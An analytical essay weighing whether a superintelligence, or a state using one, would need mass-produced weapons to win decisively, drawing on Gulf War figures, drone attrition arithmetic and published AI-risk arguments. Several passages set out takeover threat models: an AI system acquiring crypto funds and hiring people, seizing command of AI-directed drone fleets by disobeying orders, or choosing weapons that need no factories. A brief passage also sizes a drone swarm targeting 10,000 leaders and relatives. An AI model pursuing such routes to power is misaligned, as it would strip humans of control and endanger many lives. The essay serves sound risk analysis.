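*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the details of its story about the AI system Sable are invented and that a real superintelligence would do something more surprising. Sable is also not yet a superintelligence when it releases the virus. Even so, in a story limited to methods that readers would find believable, Sable needs human factories for years.

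### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a state with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have as decisive an advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. By his figures, in a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

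He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in the Gulf War, though a lead of one year would equal only ten. But the coalition was ahead in weapons its troops already had. Its main tank, the M1, had entered service in 1980, and American factories had built thousands by 1991. A state 20 years ahead in designs would still have to make the weapons.

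The F-117 stealth aircraft is the best example from that war of a few advanced machines achieving a great deal. The United States sent 42, which flew about 1,300 sorties, or about 2% of the coalition's attack sorties. The Defense Department credited them with about 40% of the strategic targets attacked, such as command bunkers and communications centres. Government auditors later concluded that 41% to 60% of their bombs had hit, not the 80% the Air Force had reported.

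Strategic targets were a small part of the air war. More than half of all air strikes, about 23,000, were against Iraq's ground forces. Each F-117 flew about 31 sorties in the six-week war. At one strike per sortie, the coalition would have needed about 740 F-117s for the strikes on ground forces alone, but the manufacturer had delivered only 59.

The coalition also had a very large conventional force. More than 500,000 American troops were in the region, along with large contingents from other countries. The coalition had more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia without being attacked, and its aircraft then bombed Iraq for 38 days before the ground war began. Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but according to later estimates, Iraq had only about 336,000 soldiers in and around Kuwait when the bombing began and little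 more than 200,000 when the ground attack began.

The tank losses still show how much quality can matter. If 3,000 tanks on each side had fought only each other, Lanchester's square law would imply that the coalition's tanks were almost 50 times as good. That is far above the 9 to 1 that RAND treats as a likely ceiling against a sophisticated peer. But aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, crews abandoned others, and Iraq was not a peer. It had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to resupply it, and its army often failed to post lookouts.

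The Gulf War supports the claim that a large technological lead can decide a war quickly, but the coalition had a large force as well as the lead. Aschenbrenner predicts that robot factories will build billions of drones and millions of interceptors, so he does not seem to expect a few weapons to be enough.

The economic growth Aschenbrenner forecasts may be too slow for his argument. He thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade at most. At 30% a year, output grows 2.2 times in three years and almost 14 times in ten, so most of the growth would come after a three-year lead had ended. The yearly doubling that Binder calculates would give eight times the output in three years, which fits Aschenbrenner's argument much better.

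For a lead of only a few months, Aschenbrenner suggests weapons that need less industry, such as a limited swarm of drones that threatens every opposing leader and official, along with their families. If 2,000 leaders and officials had four close relatives each, there would be 10,000 targets. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, 100,000 drones would be enough, or about 1% of Ukraine's annual production. The hardest parts would be getting the drones close to all those people at the same moment and stopping any survivors from ordering retaliation.

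### Losses, resupply and the size of the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They also draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies that had uses throughout the economy. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could supply them.

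They also think rivals could keep a lead from growing. A rival might train a model on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model, or sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and doubt that any will soon reach the level needed to stop a determined state.

Stealing a model matters most if a few weapons are enough to win, because the thief could then quickly match the owner. If winning takes millions of weapons, a stolen model supplies designs but no factories, and the side with more industry may win regardless of which side built the model. Theft also wouldn't protect against an AI system acting on its own, because it would give the system another set of computers to run on, in a country that might welcome its help.

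Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to retrain and firms had to reorganise. A superintelligence could do much of that work itself by planning new factories, instructing workers and rewriting the army's procedures. This would remove several of the obstacles that delayed the Replicator programme, but reasoning alone could not fix a shortage of gears or batteries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves treat the size of the likely lead as an open question.

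In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) accepts that AI at or above human level would help an army, but expects the advantage to be smaller than many people think. One reason is that a good opponent avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent it is.

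Germany took a gamble of this kind in 1940, when it sent its main attack on France through the Ardennes forest. If the French and British had understood this sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an AI system might have identified the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble.

This argument works when both sides know what the options are. The defender can toss a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, but it cannot guard a third road it has never heard of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find such a road. They and Weisiger disagree mainly about how many important options people have failed to notice, and we can learn only a little about that from past wars between human armies.

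Weisiger's second reason is attrition. Fast AI systems might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences, but the enemy would respond with jamming, nets and other countermeasures, as both sides have in Ukraine. Advanced armies have so much firepower that no weapon survives for long when they fight each other. Even an army that used AI well would therefore need a constant supply of new machines, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

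A force that receives 500 new drones a day and loses 5% of its stock each day can keep about 10,000 in action. If the enemy learns to destroy 20% a day, the same rate of production can sustain only 2,500. Better AI could reduce the losses for a while, but the enemy would then concentrate on countering whichever weapon was hurting it most.

Resupply matters much less in a very short war. An army that starts with 20,000 drones and loses 20% a day still has more than 10,000 after three days without resupply. If the enemy's government or command system collapses by then, the factories will not have affected the result. Weisiger doubts such a collapse is likely in a war between great powers. He thinks nuclear weapons would still deter a direct attack, and that nobody has a reliable way to reach computers isolated from outside networks, although Stuxnet did so once.

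Weisiger also separates winning a war from getting what the winner wants. The United States defeated Iraq's army in 1991, and again in 2003 within weeks, but could not impose the government it preferred. He does not attribute this to a lack of military capacity. That is debatable, because the American force in Iraq peaked at about 170,000 troops for 27 million people, or about six per 1,000. Army doctrine called for about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000, counting local forces.

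At that ratio, occupying every country except the United States would take about 160 million soldiers. If robots worked around the clock, a third as many, or 53 million, might be enough. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, making 53 million would take 5 to 11 years. A state might defeat its rivals with a few new weapons and still need mass production to govern them. It would need far fewer robots if, as in Pimpale's definition, it only had to stop others from developing stronger technology. An AI system that did not care whether people survived would not need an occupation force at all.

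### Weapons designed by states that had factories

Almost every weapon used in a modern war came from a state with factories, engineers and soldiers. Such states had little reason to look for a weapon that a small group could make in a rented laboratory. Ukraine fights with small drones partly because it could buy the parts by the million. The historical record may therefore reflect what suits states and understate what an attacker with no industry could do.

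The historical record is also short. Even if 26% of new weapons needed neither a large industry nor a large army to be decisive, a sample of ten would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. This calculation also assumes that a superintelligence's weapons would come from the same population as those ten.

But states have also had strong reasons to look for decisive weapons that need few units. In 1944, Germany was losing the war, was short of fuel and materials, and would fund almost any weapon that might reverse its fortunes. It built the V-2 and the Me 262, but neither did. Governments with large research budgets have looked for cheap and overwhelming weapons for a century, so the lack of good examples suggests that such weapons are hard for human engineers to find. We can't infer from this how hard they would be for a superintelligence to find.

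Groups without factories have behaved more as one would expect. On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda members used four hijacked airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people. The attack changed American policy for 20 years, but it did not defeat the United States, and it led to an invasion that drove al-Qaeda from its base in Afghanistan.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make its own weapons. According to the online article *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the cult had plenty of money but failed with two biological agents. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than it might have. The article attributes these failures to a lack of expertise, which a capable AI system could supply.

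### Choosing a weapon to suit its maker

Most commanders have to use the weapons they are given. The owner of a superintelligence, or the system itself, might be able to choose which weapon to invent. A state with car factories and a long lead could choose drones. An AI system without factories would look for a weapon that worked in small numbers, copied itself, or already belonged to somebody else. On this argument, the number of units would depend on who chose the weapon and what resources they had, so a superintelligence would not follow a single pattern.

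A planner with many options also needs only one to succeed. If ten technologies each had an independent 10% chance of being usable without a large industry, the chance that at least one was usable would be 65%. But the chances are probably not independent. If biology, nanotechnology and materials science all require long experiments, most of the ten could fail for the same reason.

A planner also cannot choose a weapon that physics does not allow or that it cannot develop in time. Living things prove that self-copying devices are possible, but it is still unsettled whether Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is feasible. *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons limited mainly by expertise, such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, from those limited by materials and industry. AI can make expertise easier to get, but a nuclear weapon would still require enrichment plants or reactors.

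Self-copying weapons are easier to make in quantity than to control. The article's most extreme example is mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might not recognise them, and scientists who once wanted to study them now urge everyone not to create them. Most states would have no use for a weapon that could kill their own people. An AI system could not catch the disease, but it might still need human workers.

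Some weapons might be so small that the distinction between few and many would matter less. By the article's calculation, an ordinary 20-foot shipping container could hold more than 20 million drones the size of a bumblebee. At one gram each, 20 million drones would weigh 20 tonnes, compared with 40,000 tonnes at two kilograms each. A builder would need far less material and could hide the finished drones in one yard. The builder would still have to assemble 20 million working machines, and batteries that small could not keep them flying for long.

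An AI system without factories would need a weapon that is effective in small numbers and takes little industry to make. These requirements often conflict, as they did for the atomic bomb, which was effective in small numbers but took a great deal of industry to build. Stuxnet came closer to meeting both, but at most it delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

States would not always choose mass production either. A state that feared sabotage might prefer a small secret project to many visible factories, even if it had the money for both. It might also develop a few special weapons to open an attack and rely on ordinary ones afterwards.

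Better estimates would help more than further analogies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody tries to work out what particular technologies would require. It suggests making specific assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop a technology or what resources they would need. Until someone does this for the weapons in these scenarios, the claim that a superintelligence would find one that needs no factory remains mostly a judgement about how much intelligence can achieve.

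### Borrowed weapons, people and institutions

A superintelligence could avoid having to invent or produce weapons by using what already exists. Bostrom mentions that it might take over human-made weapons, manipulate financial markets or gain control of political processes, though he thinks these methods might be unnecessarily slow.

Money may be the easiest thing to obtain. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. An investor gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, others gave it a cryptocurrency that it then promoted, and its holdings were worth about $51 million on paper when they wrote. They admit that selling would wipe out most of this value, but think the chatbot could still easily afford to hire people. But humans had set up the account and chosen to help the chatbot, and they did not think they were in a conflict with it.

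Larger sums would attract attention. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading system that acquired trillions of dollars. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one participant become so dominant. Ownership depends on courts and banks, and a government that recognised an AI system as an enemy could freeze its accounts. The system would have to turn its money into machines, computers or loyal people before the government acted.

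A superintelligence that took over an army's weapons would gain large numbers of them at once. It would face the same obstacles as any national cyberattack, but these would shrink if armies gave more of the work to AI. If one AI system already directs all of a country's armed drones, it would only have to disobey its orders to take control of them.

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could use an obedient robotic army and police force to rule without fear of a coup. That force would be safe for the dictator only while the AI system controlling it stayed obedient. A state that built millions of robots to dominate its rivals would also be supplying a disobedient system with a mass force it could not have built itself.

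People might also hand over control without any attack, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include among their risks. Competing governments and companies could keep giving AI systems more decisions until people no longer had much influence over the result, even if each system did what its users wanted. No weapon would be decisive, because there would be no war. The handover would probably take years, and it would depend on the robots, power stations and computers that people had built for ordinary commercial reasons.
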